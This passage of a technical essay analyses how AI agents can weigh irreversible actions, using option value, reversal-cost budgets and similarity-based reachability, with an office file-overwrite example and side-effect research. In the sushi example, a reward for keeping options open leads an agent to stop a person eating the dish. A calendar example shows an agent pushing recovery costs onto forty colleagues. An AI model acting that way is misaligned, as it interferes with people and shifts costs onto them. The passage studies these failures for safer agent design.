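Overwriting now is better only if $c$ is below 6. If $c$ is above 7, the assistant would never restore the files, so the overwrite is effectively permanent. If $c$ is between 6 and 7, the assistant would restore the files if the auditor asked, but it should not have overwritten them. An action can therefore be a mistake to take today even if it is reversible in the everyday sense and would be worth reversing.

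By acting early, the assistant gains 3 for certain and loses $c$ with probability 0.5, so it breaks even when $c$ is 6 and comes out ahead when $c$ is lower. If the probability that the auditor asks were 0.9, $c$ would have to be below about 3.3. If it were 0.1, the assistant should overwrite the folder even if it could never get the files back. A reversal cost therefore means little without the gain from acting early and the chance of regret. Firms make the same comparison when they buy equipment that they can resell only at a loss.

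The folder's actual backup is unreadable one time in ten. If the assistant pays $c$ only when the restoration works, and the auditor doesn't need the last day's edits, the break-even cost falls from 6 to about 5.9. The drop is small because losing the files completely costs only 7. With archiving, $c$ is close to 0. If archiving also freed the space, it would be worth nearly 9.5, and the assistant would have no reason to wait or to overwrite anything. A free and certain way to restore the files is therefore worth 3 (9.5 − 6.5) to an assistant that could otherwise wait.

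When an action is easy to undo, the irreversibility effect can reverse. Suppose the backup always works, restoring the files subtracts 4 from the total value, and the auditor asks for them with probability 0.65. Without learning, keeping the files is worth 6.5 and overwriting them is worth 6, so the assistant keeps them. With learning, keeping them is worth 7.55 and overwriting them is worth 7.95, so it overwrites them. The prospect of information favours overwriting here because the assistant will restore the files only if someone needs them. The OECD notes that irreversibility has many gradations in practice. A cleared forest may grow back looking the same but with different ecological features. The rule that more learning always calls for more caution is safe only for fully irreversible actions.

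### Two things called option value

In finance, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related idea by treating an investment as an option, a right the firm has to invest now or later. Anthony Fisher argued in 2000 that their option value was the same as quasi-option value. Mensink and Requate (2005) showed that the two values differ, in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. Traeger (2013) worked out how they are related in *What's the Option?*.

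Traeger compares three decision makers. The first thinks the choice is now or never. The second knows that it can act later but doesn't expect to learn anything. The third expects to learn before the second period. Write $V^n$, $V^p$ and $V^l$ for the values they expect, with 1 for acting now and 0 for holding off. Then

$$\text{QOV} = V^l(0) - V^p(0),$$

$$\text{DPOV} = \max_{x \in \{0,1\}} V^l(x) \;-\; \max_{x \in \{0,1\}} V^n(x).$$

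Quasi-option value (QOV) is what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait. The Dixit–Pindyck value (DPOV) is how much a decision maker gains from being able to wait and learn, compared with making the best now-or-never choice. In the two-week example without a backup, QOV is 1.5. DPOV is 0.5, because the best plan is worth 6.5 and the best now-or-never choice is worth 6.

Traeger also needs a third quantity, the simple option value (SOV), which is $V^p(0) - V^n(0)$. It measures the benefit of being able to act later even without learning anything. The table gives all three for different probabilities that the auditor asks for the files. Overwriting now is worth 6 in every row.

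| Probability | Waiting, with learning | QOV | SOV | DPOV | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 | Overwrite |
| 0.4 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | Overwrite |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Wait |
| 0.7 | 7.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | Wait |

Quasi-option value (QOV) is highest in a row where the assistant should overwrite the folder, so it doesn't measure how strongly the assistant should hold back. Traeger's rule is to wait if QOV + SOV exceeds the net present value, which is the value of acting now minus the value of never acting. When the probability is 0.4, the net present value is 6 − 4 = 2 and QOV + SOV is only 1.8, so the assistant should overwrite the folder. DPOV is easier to use for the decision, since a positive value always means that waiting is better. When it is zero, the ordinary now-or-never comparison gives the right answer.

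Authors use these terms inconsistently, so a reader has to check which meaning each author intends. The OECD chapter defines quasi-option value as the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate commitments, which is 0.5 in the example, not 1.5. Environmental economists also use "option value" for a different quantity, the premium that people who dislike risk might pay to keep a resource available. This premium can be negative.

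The OECD also warns against adding quasi-option value to a project's other benefits. Quasi-option value measures the gain from planning properly, so someone who already plans properly has no further gain to add. Likewise, if an AI agent's model includes what it will observe later and its reward covers everything people may want, maximizing expected reward already accounts for the value of waiting, and a bonus for keeping options open would count that value twice. The bonus makes sense for an agent that ignores future information or has an incomplete reward, and real agents' rewards are usually incomplete.

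### Where the effect fails

Waiting for information gains nothing if the information doesn't arrive in time. If the auditor won't decide until the files are useless, the assistant is back to comparing 6 with 5. The information must also be able to change the decision. If the files will be worth either 10 or 4, the assistant will keep them next week in both cases, so the quasi-option value is zero however uncertain their value is.

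The source of the information also matters. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call the original assumption "independent learning", because information arrives over time whatever people decide. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, uses the release of genetically modified organisms to examine the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment brings information, and shows that the effect can then disappear. An old office folder poses a similar problem on a small scale, since the surest way to find out whether anybody uses it is to remove it and wait for complaints. If overwriting were the only way to find out, waiting would be worth 5 and the assistant would overwrite. Archiving would bring the same complaints, but the assistant could still respond to them.

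The original result covers all-or-nothing choices, but many decisions are about how much to do. Larry Epstein analyzed such decisions in 1980. Let $J(x_1, \xi)$ be the best expected benefit still obtainable after choosing an amount $x_1$ in the first period and then forming beliefs $\xi$. Epstein showed that if the slope $\partial J/\partial x_1$ is a concave function of $\xi$, the prospect of better information lowers the best $x_1$ or leaves it unchanged, and if the slope is convex, it raises the best $x_1$ or leaves it unchanged. This is because better information spreads out later beliefs, and spreading out the inputs of a concave function lowers its average, while the opposite holds for a convex one. The slope may not curve the way the irreversibility effect requires.

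Epstein gave the example of a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price can make the firm buy more machines or fewer, depending on how easily workers can replace them. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) replies that the irreversibility effect still holds if flexibility means the range of output the firm can produce later. The firm is more flexible with fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, and with more machines if they can't. In both cases, the prospect of learning the price leads it to choose the more flexible option. Defining flexibility this way preserves the effect but makes it less useful, because a designer would have to work out which choice was more flexible before applying it.

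Narain and colleagues accept another of Epstein's examples as a real failure. A person divides wealth between spending and saving over three periods, and will learn the return on the second period's savings before choosing how much to save in that period. Saving more at the start keeps more options open. But someone who strongly prefers steady spending will save less at the start if they expect to learn the return, because the information makes the later periods better and they want some of that benefit now.

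Economists also disagreed about whether risk aversion caused such failures. Charles Kolstad argued in 1996 that risk aversion could be separated from the irreversibility effect, while Christian Gollier and colleagues suggested in 2000 that it couldn't. Narain and colleagues ran simulations that varied the dislike of risk and the dislike of uneven spending independently. The irreversibility effect failed only when people disliked uneven spending, whatever their attitude to risk, which supports Kolstad.

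They consider this failure a special case, because analysts normally add up the benefits from different periods. Reinforcement learning usually adds up discounted rewards in the same way, so the savings example is probably not a serious problem for an AI agent. But the backup that costs 4 to restore shows that adding up benefits doesn't guarantee the effect when an action can be undone at a cost.

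### When waiting is also irreversible

Preserving files often closes off other options, though the original argument assumes it keeps everything open. Suppose a colleague needs the space for a job that has to start this week. If the assistant keeps the files, it can't use the space for anything valuable next week. Waiting is then worth 5 with or without learning, and the assistant should overwrite the folder. If there is a probability $q$ that the space can still be used for the job next week, waiting is worth $5 + 1.5q$, so it is better only when $q$ is above 2/3.

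Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, reaches a similar conclusion about investment in environmental policy. People should invest less if they might be unable to cut back later and more if they might be unable to expand later. If both are possible, the best level could be higher or lower than it would be with full reversibility. The OECD points out that climate policy involves both risks. Money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but without that spending, damage to the climate may be irreversible. Irreversibility can therefore be a reason to spend more or to spend less, and choosing between them requires estimates of both losses.

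Pausing to ask a person is therefore not always the safe choice for an AI agent. Delaying an email by ten minutes usually does little harm, but a pause that makes a bid miss the client's deadline is as irreversible as overwriting a file.

### Future tasks as options

In reinforcement learning, the closest counterpart to option value is the method that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 for avoiding side effects. They assume that an agent will have to do another task in the same environment once it has finished the present one, but doesn't know which. The agent earns an auxiliary reward for remaining able to do it:

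$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s).$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is $i$. Each task consists of reaching one goal state, and $V_i^*(s)$ is the expected discounted reward for reaching it as fast as possible from $s$. $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task has just ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, because the method treats $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the task ends at any given step. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the future task matters compared with the current one.

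The sum has the same structure as the 6.5 in the folder example. It takes the best the agent can do on each possible next task, then averages over tasks. This assumes that the agent fully learns what the second task is before starting it. If the agent expected to start still unsure what people wanted, the formula would have to average over tasks before choosing the best policy, and keeping options open would be worth less.

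Rewarding an agent for being able to return to the starting state is a special case of rewarding it for being able to complete future tasks, with that return as the only task. If the present task requires even one irreversible step, the agent loses the whole reward, whereas with many future tasks it still has a reason to keep the remaining ones possible.

This auxiliary reward also gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues show how easily this happens in a world of two states. The world moves from the first state to the second unless the agent stops it, and it can't move back. The first might be a room with a dish of sushi in it and the second the same room after someone has eaten the dish. With $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ for the probabilities that the next task will require the first or the second state, the agent does better by stopping the change if

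$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1).$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent will protect the dish from the diner even if it is only a tenth as likely to need the dish as to need the empty plate. If it protects the dish, it can still get the empty plate in one step, but once the diner has eaten the dish, the agent can't get it back.

The remedy is to add a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The method imagines a second agent that has followed this policy since the start and then pursues the same future task. The real agent receives the reward only once both have reached the goal:

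$$V_i^*(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\right],$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states of the real and imagined agents, and $N_i$ is the number of steps each needs. If the diner would have eaten the sushi by default, the imagined agent can never reach a goal that includes the dish. That goal then pays nothing whatever the real agent does, so it has no reason to take the dish away.

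Krakovna and colleagues tested the method on the sushi and box grids and on a new grid with a vase on the shortest path to the goal. Two larger grids contain coins to collect and boxes that the agent can push into places where they get permanently stuck. Since a coin disappears when the agent collects it, the agent can't do these tasks reversibly. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode at the end of training.

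| Auxiliary reward | Vase | Box | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, computed exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, estimated by a neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The baseline made no difference to these results, but in the sushi grid the exact agent interfered in every episode without the baseline and in none with it. The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes, and the neural network meant to replace it failed to prevent about a third of the side effects. The experiment shows that keeping many possible tasks achievable works better than preserving one way back, but it provides little evidence about agents that work on real computers.

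The method also differs from the economists' calculation, which can favor postponing the task. Krakovna and colleagues set $\beta$ as high as they could while the agent still completed its task, so the auxiliary reward can change how the agent does the task but can't make it leave the task undone. Suppose there are two equally likely future tasks, one that needs the old files and one that needs the space. Without a backup or discounting, overwriting the folder lowers the auxiliary reward by $0.5\beta$. Setting $\beta$ to 7 would reproduce the expected loss of 3.5, and the assistant would wait. But if its task is to free the space this week and overwriting is the only way, the tuning rule keeps $\beta$ below 6, and the assistant overwrites the folder.

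### A forecast of what people will want

Both approaches need a probability distribution over what people will want later. In the folder example, this is the chance that the auditor asks, and changing it from 0.5 to 0.4 reverses the decision. In the maize example, Fisher and Hanemann assumed that every outcome within a range was equally likely and that preservation had a 25% chance of bringing any benefit. The OECD admits that nobody knows the probabilities of some climate risks, and suggests that waiting may at least provide better information about them.

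Krakovna and colleagues used a uniform distribution over all possible goal states. This means the designer doesn't have to predict future tasks, but it is itself a strong assumption. It makes a request for the signed contract only as likely as a request for any other arrangement of files on the drive. It also gives every task the same reward, although the auditor's request is worth more than three times as much as the space. Because the tasks are states, describing one part of the world in more detail changes the forecast, as with relative reachability.

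They suggest learning the distribution from human feedback instead. This should work well for common requests, such as reopening last month's contract. It is less promising for a folder that nobody has opened in years, because past requests would give it almost no weight until an auditor asked for it.

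## Reversal cost: what it takes to undo an action

In the two-week example, the cost of restoring the files was given. An agent would have to work out that cost itself, and discounted reachability helps little because the only cost it includes is delay. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a term for other costs, but leave the details to later work.

An action's reversal cost is the total cost of the actions needed to return to the state before it. Economists have studied how reversal costs change what a firm should do, and researchers in automated planning have worked out how a program could calculate them.

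### Buying at one price and selling at another

If a firm buys a machine for 100, the investment is fully reversible if the firm can resell the machine for 100, and irreversible if nobody will take it at any price. *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (Abel and Eberly, 1996) also models the cases in between, where the firm can resell capital but only for less than it paid. The loss on resale is the reversal cost, which ranges from zero for a fully reversible investment to the whole purchase price for an irreversible one.

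*A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty* (Abel and Eberly, 1993) gives two reasons for the gap in price. The machine may be useful only to the firm that ordered it, or buyers may be unable to tell good used machines from bad ones and so offer less for all of them. Kenneth Arrow had observed in 1968 that firms often can't resell equipment for what they paid, but for simplicity he assumed they couldn't resell it at all.

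The gap creates a range in which the firm should neither buy nor sell. Let $q$ be the value to the firm of one more installed machine, $p^+$ the purchase price and $p^-$ the resale price. If there are no fixed costs, the firm buys when $q > p^+$, sells when $q < p^-$ and otherwise does nothing. If the purchase price is 100 and the resale price is 60, a firm that values a machine at 80 shouldn't buy one or sell one it already has. If the resale price is zero, the firm never sells, because $q$ is always positive. An outsider would think the investment was irreversible, although nothing prevents a sale.

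A fixed cost for each transaction has a similar effect even when the buying and selling prices are the same. Suppose the firm can buy and sell machines at 100, but each transaction costs 50 in paperwork, and installing or removing $n$ machines costs $n^2/2$. The best number to trade is the difference between $q$ and 100, which gains the firm $(q-100)^2/2 - 50$. This is positive only if $q$ is below 90 or above 110, so the firm trades more than ten machines at once or none. Similarly, an office assistant that has to interrupt an administrator for every restoration may do better to wait until it has several small mistakes to undo and ask once.

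The 1996 paper states the rule in terms of user costs, meaning the cost to the firm of holding a unit of capital for a period. The user cost for buying, $c_U$, is higher than the one for selling, $c_L$. The firm buys or sells capital only as needed to keep the extra revenue from its last unit of capital between the two. According to the working-paper version of *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility*, even a small gap between the purchase and resale prices puts these user costs closer to their values under complete irreversibility than to those under costless reversibility.

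This is probably because a firm that is slightly too large or too small loses very little by staying that way but loses the price gap each time it trades and has to trade back. A small reversal cost can therefore justify a lot of caution when acting now gains little and conditions keep changing. The same cost matters less when acting now gains a lot, as it did when the assistant needed the disk space.

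### Undoing as a planning problem

In automated planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Research on undoing actions grew partly out of efforts to recover from failed plans. Eiter, Erdem and Faber, in *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, describe a shopping agent that picks up the wrong, more expensive milk and would run out of money at the till. If it notices in time, it can put the milk back, take the right one and continue its plan. They proposed preparing a library of reverse plans in advance, so that the agent could look one up instead of computing it while shopping. Their 2008 article, *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, uses the same idea to distinguish sequences that an agent can undo from those it cannot.

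Undoing an action would be ordinary planning if the planner knew which earlier state to restore. *On Reversing Actions* notes that it generally doesn't, because it is looking for one plan that works whichever state the agent acted in. For example, a command that makes a folder private has the same result whether the whole company could open the folder before or only three people could, and no single plan restores the right access in both cases.

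*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for checking whether an agent can undo an action in every state where the action is possible. The undo plans can include observations, so the agent can choose its next step based on what it observes. One motive was cloud computing, where administrators have a fixed set of commands, some of which restart a server and may lose settings that no command can restore.

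Undoing an action can take more than the opposite command. In one of Daum and colleagues' test problems, a satellite switches off an instrument. Switching it on again wipes its calibration, so the satellite also has to turn towards a calibration target, and the steps needed depend on where it was pointing.

*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, by Med, Chrpa and colleagues (2024), extends the idea of reversibility to actions with several possible outcomes. An action is weakly reversible if the agent has some chance of returning to the original state from every outcome, and strongly reversible if it is certain to return eventually. In their example, someone airs a room by opening the door and the window. Closing the window in a draught may break it, so the airing is only weakly reversible if there is no other way to close it. If shutting the door first stops the draught,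 the window can be closed safely and the airing is strongly reversible.

If the door fails to shut, the person tries again. Med and colleagues assume what planners call fairness, which means that if an agent repeats an action forever, each of the action's possible outcomes keeps occurring. Under this assumption the door eventually shuts, but there is no limit on how many attempts it takes.

### Reversal within a budget

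That missing limit matters when each attempt has a cost. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) gave every action a positive cost and asked how much it might cost an agent to return to the state it was in before acting.

Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and ends up in state $s'$, one of the possible outcomes. It then follows a reverse policy $\Pi_s$. Let $\text{best}_s(\Pi_s,s')$ be the cost of the cheapest way the recovery could go and $\text{worst}_s(\Pi_s,s')$ the cost of the most expensive. The best-case and worst-case reversal costs are

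$$\text{brc}(a) = \max_{s,\,s'} \text{best}_s(\Pi_s,s'), \qquad \text{wrc}(a) = \max_{s,\,s'} \text{worst}_s(\Pi_s,s').$$

The action $a$ is weakly reversible within a budget $k$ if some policy keeps the best-case cost at or below $k$. It is strongly reversible within $k$ if some policy that is certain to undo the action keeps the worst-case cost at or below $k$. Both formulas take the maximum over the outcomes of $a$, so even weak reversibility accounts for the worst outcome and assumes the best case only during the recovery.

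Canonaco and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that shops online for a user. Every action costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10:

```
NO CANDIDATE --search (1)--> CANDIDATE
CANDIDATE ----add (1)-----> IN CART
                            or NO CANDIDATE, if the item has sold out
IN CART ------remove (1)--> CANDIDATE
IN CART ------order (1)---> NOT SHIPPED or SHIPPED
NOT SHIPPED --cancel (1)--> NO CANDIDATE
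SHIPPED ------return (10)-> NO CANDIDATE
```

Adding an item to the cart is strongly reversible within a budget of 1. The agent removes the item if it is in the cart, or searches again if it has sold out. Either step always returns the agent to CANDIDATE.

An order is harder to undo. If the item hasn't shipped, the agent cancels, searches and adds an item to the cart, at a cost of 3. If it has shipped, the agent has to return it instead of cancelling, which brings the total to 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. The best-case reversal cost is therefore 12. But adding the item can fail any number of times, and each failure sends the agent back to search again, so the worst-case cost has no upper bound. This is true even though the agent is certain to get back to IN CART eventually, assuming fairness.

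Any loop in the recovery has this effect, because each pass through it adds to the cost. Canonaco and colleagues prove that the worst-case cost of a strong reverse policy is finite exactly when the policy contains no loop that the agent could enter. Some strongly reversible actions therefore have a finite worst-case cost and others don't. This distinction doesn't arise for weakly reversible actions, because the lowest-cost route back always has a finite cost.

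One proposed use of the budgets is to decide when an agent needs a person's approval. An agent could add items to a cart freely but ask before placing an order. A small weak budget wouldn't be enough for this, because it shows only that recovery within that budget is possible.

### What 1,871 actions show

Canonaco and colleagues tested the method on 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems. The program finds a weak budget by treating every uncertain action as if the agent could choose its outcome, then searching for the lowest-cost plan. This took about 0.05 seconds per action on a laptop. Finding a strong budget requires a search over whole policies, which took about 4 seconds.

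| Result, with every action costing 1 | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Weakly reversible | 900 |
| – with a finite worst-case cost | 383 |
| – certain to get back, but with no limit on the cost | 506 |
| – with no certain way back found | 10 |
| – with partial policies that conflicted | 1 |
| Irreversible from every state | 158 |
| Unclassified | 813 |

Of the 506 actions with unbounded cost, 504 come from a single problem about air travel, so the total is poor evidence of how common such actions are. In the other 19 problems, 383 of the 396 weakly reversible actions also have a finite worst-case cost. None of the finite worst-case costs is above 2, so an agent needs at most two steps to undo any action that passed the strictest test.

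The program leaves 43% of the actions unclassified, mainly because it looks for a single policy that can undo the action from every state in which the action is possible, including states that might never occur. Actions that erase a detail without first checking what it was, such as the command that makes a folder private, therefore can't get a strong certificate. For this reason, the program didn't look for a budget for 693 of the actions.

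For the rest, it searches only recovery steps that involve features mentioned in the action's preconditions. A lower-cost recovery may exist outside that range, so the budgets are upper limits. Similarly, an action whose cost has no limit within that range may have one when other steps are considered.

A quicker test can reject a proposed budget without finding a way to undo the action. It calculates a lower bound on the reversal cost, and if this exceeds the budget, the agent can't undo the action within it. A budget that passes may still be too small, because the true cost can be higher than the bound. Canonaco and colleagues ran the test on 1,178 actions, and it rejected a budget of 1 for 788 of them but a budget of 10 for only 64.

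The costs were artificial. When Canonaco and colleagues replaced the uniform cost of 1 with a cost that rises with the number of features an action involves, the average weak budget rose from 4.5 to 17.2, but every action kept its classification. A budget of 10 is therefore meaningful only once someone has defined the units. For an office assistant, the designer would have to put money, working hours and machine time on one scale.

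### Exact return and missing probabilities

Like reachability, these budgets require the agent to return to exactly the earlier state. The folder example gives the following costs if each step costs 1:

| Action | State to return to | Best-case cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | START | 1 | 1 |
| Overwrite | START | No way back | No way back |
| Overwrite | RECOVERED, without the last day's edits | 5 | No certain way back |
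| Send, if states record only files and mailboxes | START | 1 | 1 |
| Send, if states also record what the client knows | START | No way back | No way back |

Overwriting has no finite reversal cost, because no amount of work can recover the last day's edits. If the team would accept the backup instead, the assistant can restore it with a budget of 5, but only if the backup is readable. The weak budget would still be 5 even if the backup were readable only one time in a million.

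The requirement to restore the exact earlier state also explains why the shopping agent's worst-case cost is unbounded. To undo the order, the agent has to put the item back in the cart, and that step can fail repeatedly. A user who regrets the purchase probably doesn't want the item in the cart. If the agent only had to get rid of the order, the cost would be 1 to cancel it or 10 to return the item, so the worst-case cost would be 10.

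The method doesn't calculate an expected cost, because the planning models it uses list the possible outcomes of an action without giving their probabilities. Canonaco and colleagues say that adding probabilities would turn the task into a different kind of problem, known as stochastic shortest-path planning. In that kind of problem, the lowest expected cost $C(x;y)$ of getting from state $x$ to state $y$ satisfies

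$$C(y;y)=0, \qquad C(x;y) = \min_a \Bigl[c(a) + \sum_z P(z \mid x,a)\, C(z;y)\Bigr] \quad \text{for } x \neq y.$$

This has the same form as the calculation of reachability, with costs added up in place of a discount.

Suppose the shopping agent has probability $p$ of adding the item on each attempt. The average cost of searching and adding is then $2/p$, so the average cost of undoing a shipped order is $10 + 2/p$. For $p = 0.9$, this average is about 12.2, and the chance that the actual cost exceeds 20 is one in 100,000. For $p = 0.01$, the average is 210. The worst-case cost is unbounded in both cases, but most people would accept the risk only when $p = 0.9$.

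Even a failure that changes nothing can remove the worst-case limit on what it takes to undo an action. If the command that restores an archived folder occasionally timed out, the assistant would repeat it, with no maximum number of attempts, so archiving would have no worst-case limit either. Almost any operation on a real network can time out, so a designer who modelled timeouts accurately would find few actions with a finite strong budget. A limit that holds with a set probability, such as 99%, would probably be more useful, but the designer would need to know how likely timeouts are to calculate it.

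Assuming fairness, meaning that an action retried often enough will eventually succeed, can make a recovery look better than it is. The assumption is reasonable for a busy server, which will eventually respond, but wrong for a discontinued product, because the agent could repeat its search and add steps forever without success.

The formula gives an infinite expected cost whenever recovery can fail permanently. The overwritten folder, for example, has a 0.1 chance of ending in LOST, from which the assistant cannot reach RECOVERED. The designer can keep the expected cost finite by assigning a penalty $L$ to losing the files. If the attempt adds 5 whether or not it works, the expected cost is $5 + 0.1L$, or 15 if the files are worth 100. This figure is sensible, but most of it depends on what the files are worth rather than how hard they are to restore.

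### Who pays

Canonaco and colleagues give each action a single cost, regardless of who bears it. Returning the shopping agent's item has a cost of 10, but the user may spend an hour at the post office while the shop pays for postage and can no longer sell the item as new. If the cost covers only the user's share, an agent could order five sizes of a shirt, keep one and treat the other four orders as easy to undo, even though the returns would be expensive for the shop.

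An agent that minimizes only its own effort may also choose a worse way of recovering. Suppose an assistant has moved a meeting by mistake in forty people's calendars. It can correct all the entries itself with 5 units of effort, or spend 1 unit on an email asking everyone to correct their own. If each person's correction takes 1 unit, the email takes 41 units in total, but an assistant that counts only its own effort would still send it.

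Adding up everyone's costs would prevent this but hide how they are shared. A designer could instead record each party's cost separately and set a limit for each. For example, the assistant might be free to use up to an hour of its own computing time but need permission before taking ten minutes of a client's. It would then have to identify who would do the work, which isn't always clear before something goes wrong.

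Even for the firm with the machine, the seller's loss may not be a loss overall. If buyers can't judge quality, one of them may pay 60 for a machine that turns out to be worth 100, and the buyer gains the 40 that the seller loses. If the machine is useful only to the original firm, nobody gains that 40. The firm has the same reason for caution in both cases, because the price gap is the same.

### Undoing a sequence

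Agents usually take many actions before anyone checks the result. Daum and colleagues show that an agent that can undo each of its actions can always return to its initial state by undoing the last action first and working backwards. If undoing the $i$-th action costs at most $k_i$ in the state where the agent took it, undoing the whole sequence costs at most $k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_n$.

Small reversal costs can add up. With a limit of 12 per action, the shopping agent could place a hundred orders, and undoing them could cost 1,200 even if every item stayed in stock. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the total cost of returning to an agreed point, such as the last time a person checked the work.

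An earlier action can also make a later one harder to undo. Suppose a company keeps copies of a price list on a laptop, a server and a tape. Fetching the tape costs 50, while copying the list from one machine to another costs 1.

| What the assistant deletes | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|
| The laptop copy only | 1 |
| The server copy only | 1 |
| Both | 51 |

While all three copies exist, the assistant can undo deleting either the laptop copy or the server copy at a cost of 1. If it deletes both, undoing the deletions costs 51, which is 50 to fetch the tape and 1 to make the other copy. Without the tape, it could not restore either one. The rule for adding up costs still holds, because deleting the server copy costs 50 to undo once the laptop copy is gone. An assistant that calculated both costs at the start and added them would get 2 instead of 51.

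The certificates that Canonaco and colleagues use avoid this mistake because they must hold in every state where the action is possible, but they can be far too pessimistic. To cover every such state, the budget for deleting the laptop copy would have to be 50, even on a day when the server copy was safe.

Adding up the costs of reversing each action can also overstate what it takes to get back. In an example from Eiter and colleagues, an agent moves a block four times, twice by throwing it and twice by carrying it. The agent can carry the block straight back to its starting place instead of reversing each move. An agent should therefore plan its return from its current state, which requires a record of the state it wants to return to.

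People often want to undo one early action and keep everything that came after it. Suppose the assistant renames a folder on Monday, which has a reversal cost of 1, and on Tuesday creates 200 links to the folder under its new name. If each link also has a reversal cost of 1, undoing both days' work in reverse order has a total cost of 201. If the team wants the old name back but also wants to keep the links, the assistant has to rename the folder and repair every link. This produces a state that has never existed, so a measure based on returning to an earlier state doesn't assign it a reversal cost.

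## Partial recovery: restoring some of what was lost

People who undo a mistake seldom get back exactly what they had, so a measure that accepts only an exact return gives the wrong answer for most real actions. The overwritten folder has a reachability of 0 because the backup lacks the last day's edits, but it would also have a reachability of 0 with no backup at all. In *Persistence and reversibility*, a report on ways to help wild animals, Eckerström Liedholm (2019) argues that, strictly speaking, no action can be fully reversed, because the repaired world always differs at least slightly from one in which the action never happened. Even restoring the archived folder probably adds a line to a log somewhere, which the model doesn't include. It is more useful to measure the residue, the difference that remains after the best available recovery.

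### Scoring a near miss

In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues extend reachability to cover this. They had large state spaces in mind, where an agent may never reach a given state but can reach others much like it. The designer supplies a distance $\delta$ between states. At every step the agent earns $e^{-\delta}$, which is 1 at the target and falls towards 0 as the agent's state becomes less like it. The similarity-based reachability of $y$ from $x$ is the most the agent can collect:

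$$R_{\gamma,\delta}(x;y) = \max_\pi \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\delta(x_t^\pi,\,y)}\right],$$

where $x_t^\pi$ is the state after $t$ steps of policy $\pi$. The factors $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1, so this is an average of nearness over time in which early steps count most. The undiscounted version uses only the nearness the agent can achieve in the long run:

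$$R_{1,\delta}(x;y) = \max_\pi \lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\delta(x_t^\pi,\,y)}\right].$$

Ordinary reachability is the special case in which only an exact match counts. The designer sets the distance to 0 for the target and to infinity for every other state. The agent then earns 0 per step until it reaches the target at step $N$ and 1 per step from then on, which adds up to $\gamma^N$. Without discounting, the measure is the probability of ever reaching the target.

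This proof assumes that the agent can stay at the target. If the agent can reach the target in one step but must leave immediately and can never return, then with $\gamma = 0.95$, ordinary reachability is 0.95 and the similarity-based version is about 0.05. The lower figure seems better for judging a repair, since a folder that reappears for a minute and then disappears is still lost.

For the overwritten folder, let the distance from START be 0.2 for RECOVERED and infinite for LOST. Let it also be infinite while the assistant is still working on the backup. The backup is readable with probability 0.9 and takes five steps to restore, so

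$$R_{1,\delta} = 0.9 \times e^{-0.2} \approx 0.74, \qquad R_{0.95,\delta} = 0.95^5 \times 0.9 \times e^{-0.2} \approx 0.57 .$$

Archiving scores 1 and 0.95, as before. Overwriting now falls between archiving the folder and destroying the only copy, where most people would put it. Its score of 0.57 depends on how bad the five steps of waiting are. If nobody needs the files in the meantime, a distance of 1 during the wait might be fairer, and the score would rise to about 0.65.

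Using similarity also fixes much of the problem that breaking one vase received the same penalty as breaking a hundred. If each broken vase adds 0.1 to the distance and nobody can mend it, the undiscounted penalty $1-R$ is about 0.10 for one vase, 0.63 for ten and almost exactly 1 for a hundred.

### What the distance function decides

Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of distance open, so whoever chooses it now makes most of the judgement about what matters. Suppose the shared folder holds 50 files, and the company can afford only one way of protecting them. The nightly backup would save all 50 but lose the last day's changes to 10 of them, which took a colleague eight hours to make. A live copy would keep every change to the 25 files that people have opened recently but lose the other 25, which are short forms that the staff could fill in again in two hours.

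One reasonable distance is the share of files that are missing or out of date. Another is the number of 40-hour working weeks people would need to redo what was lost. The scores below are $e^{-\delta}$ for a successful recovery.

| Recovery from | Distance by files | Score | Distance by work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Live copy | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

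The backup is better when measured by the first distance, and the live copy is better when measured by the second. Both distances are reasonable. An auditor who wants a complete set of records would probably choose the first, and the colleague who did the eight hours' work would choose the second.

The score also depends on the units of distance. If the designer counts working days instead of weeks, the backup's distance by work rises from 0.2 to 1 and its score falls from 0.82 to 0.37, although the actual loss is the same. A coin toss between full restoration and total loss scores 0.5, so the agent prefers the toss to any certain recovery with a distance above about 0.69. It would therefore choose the coin toss over a backup that was certain to work if distance were measured in days, but not if it were measured in weeks.

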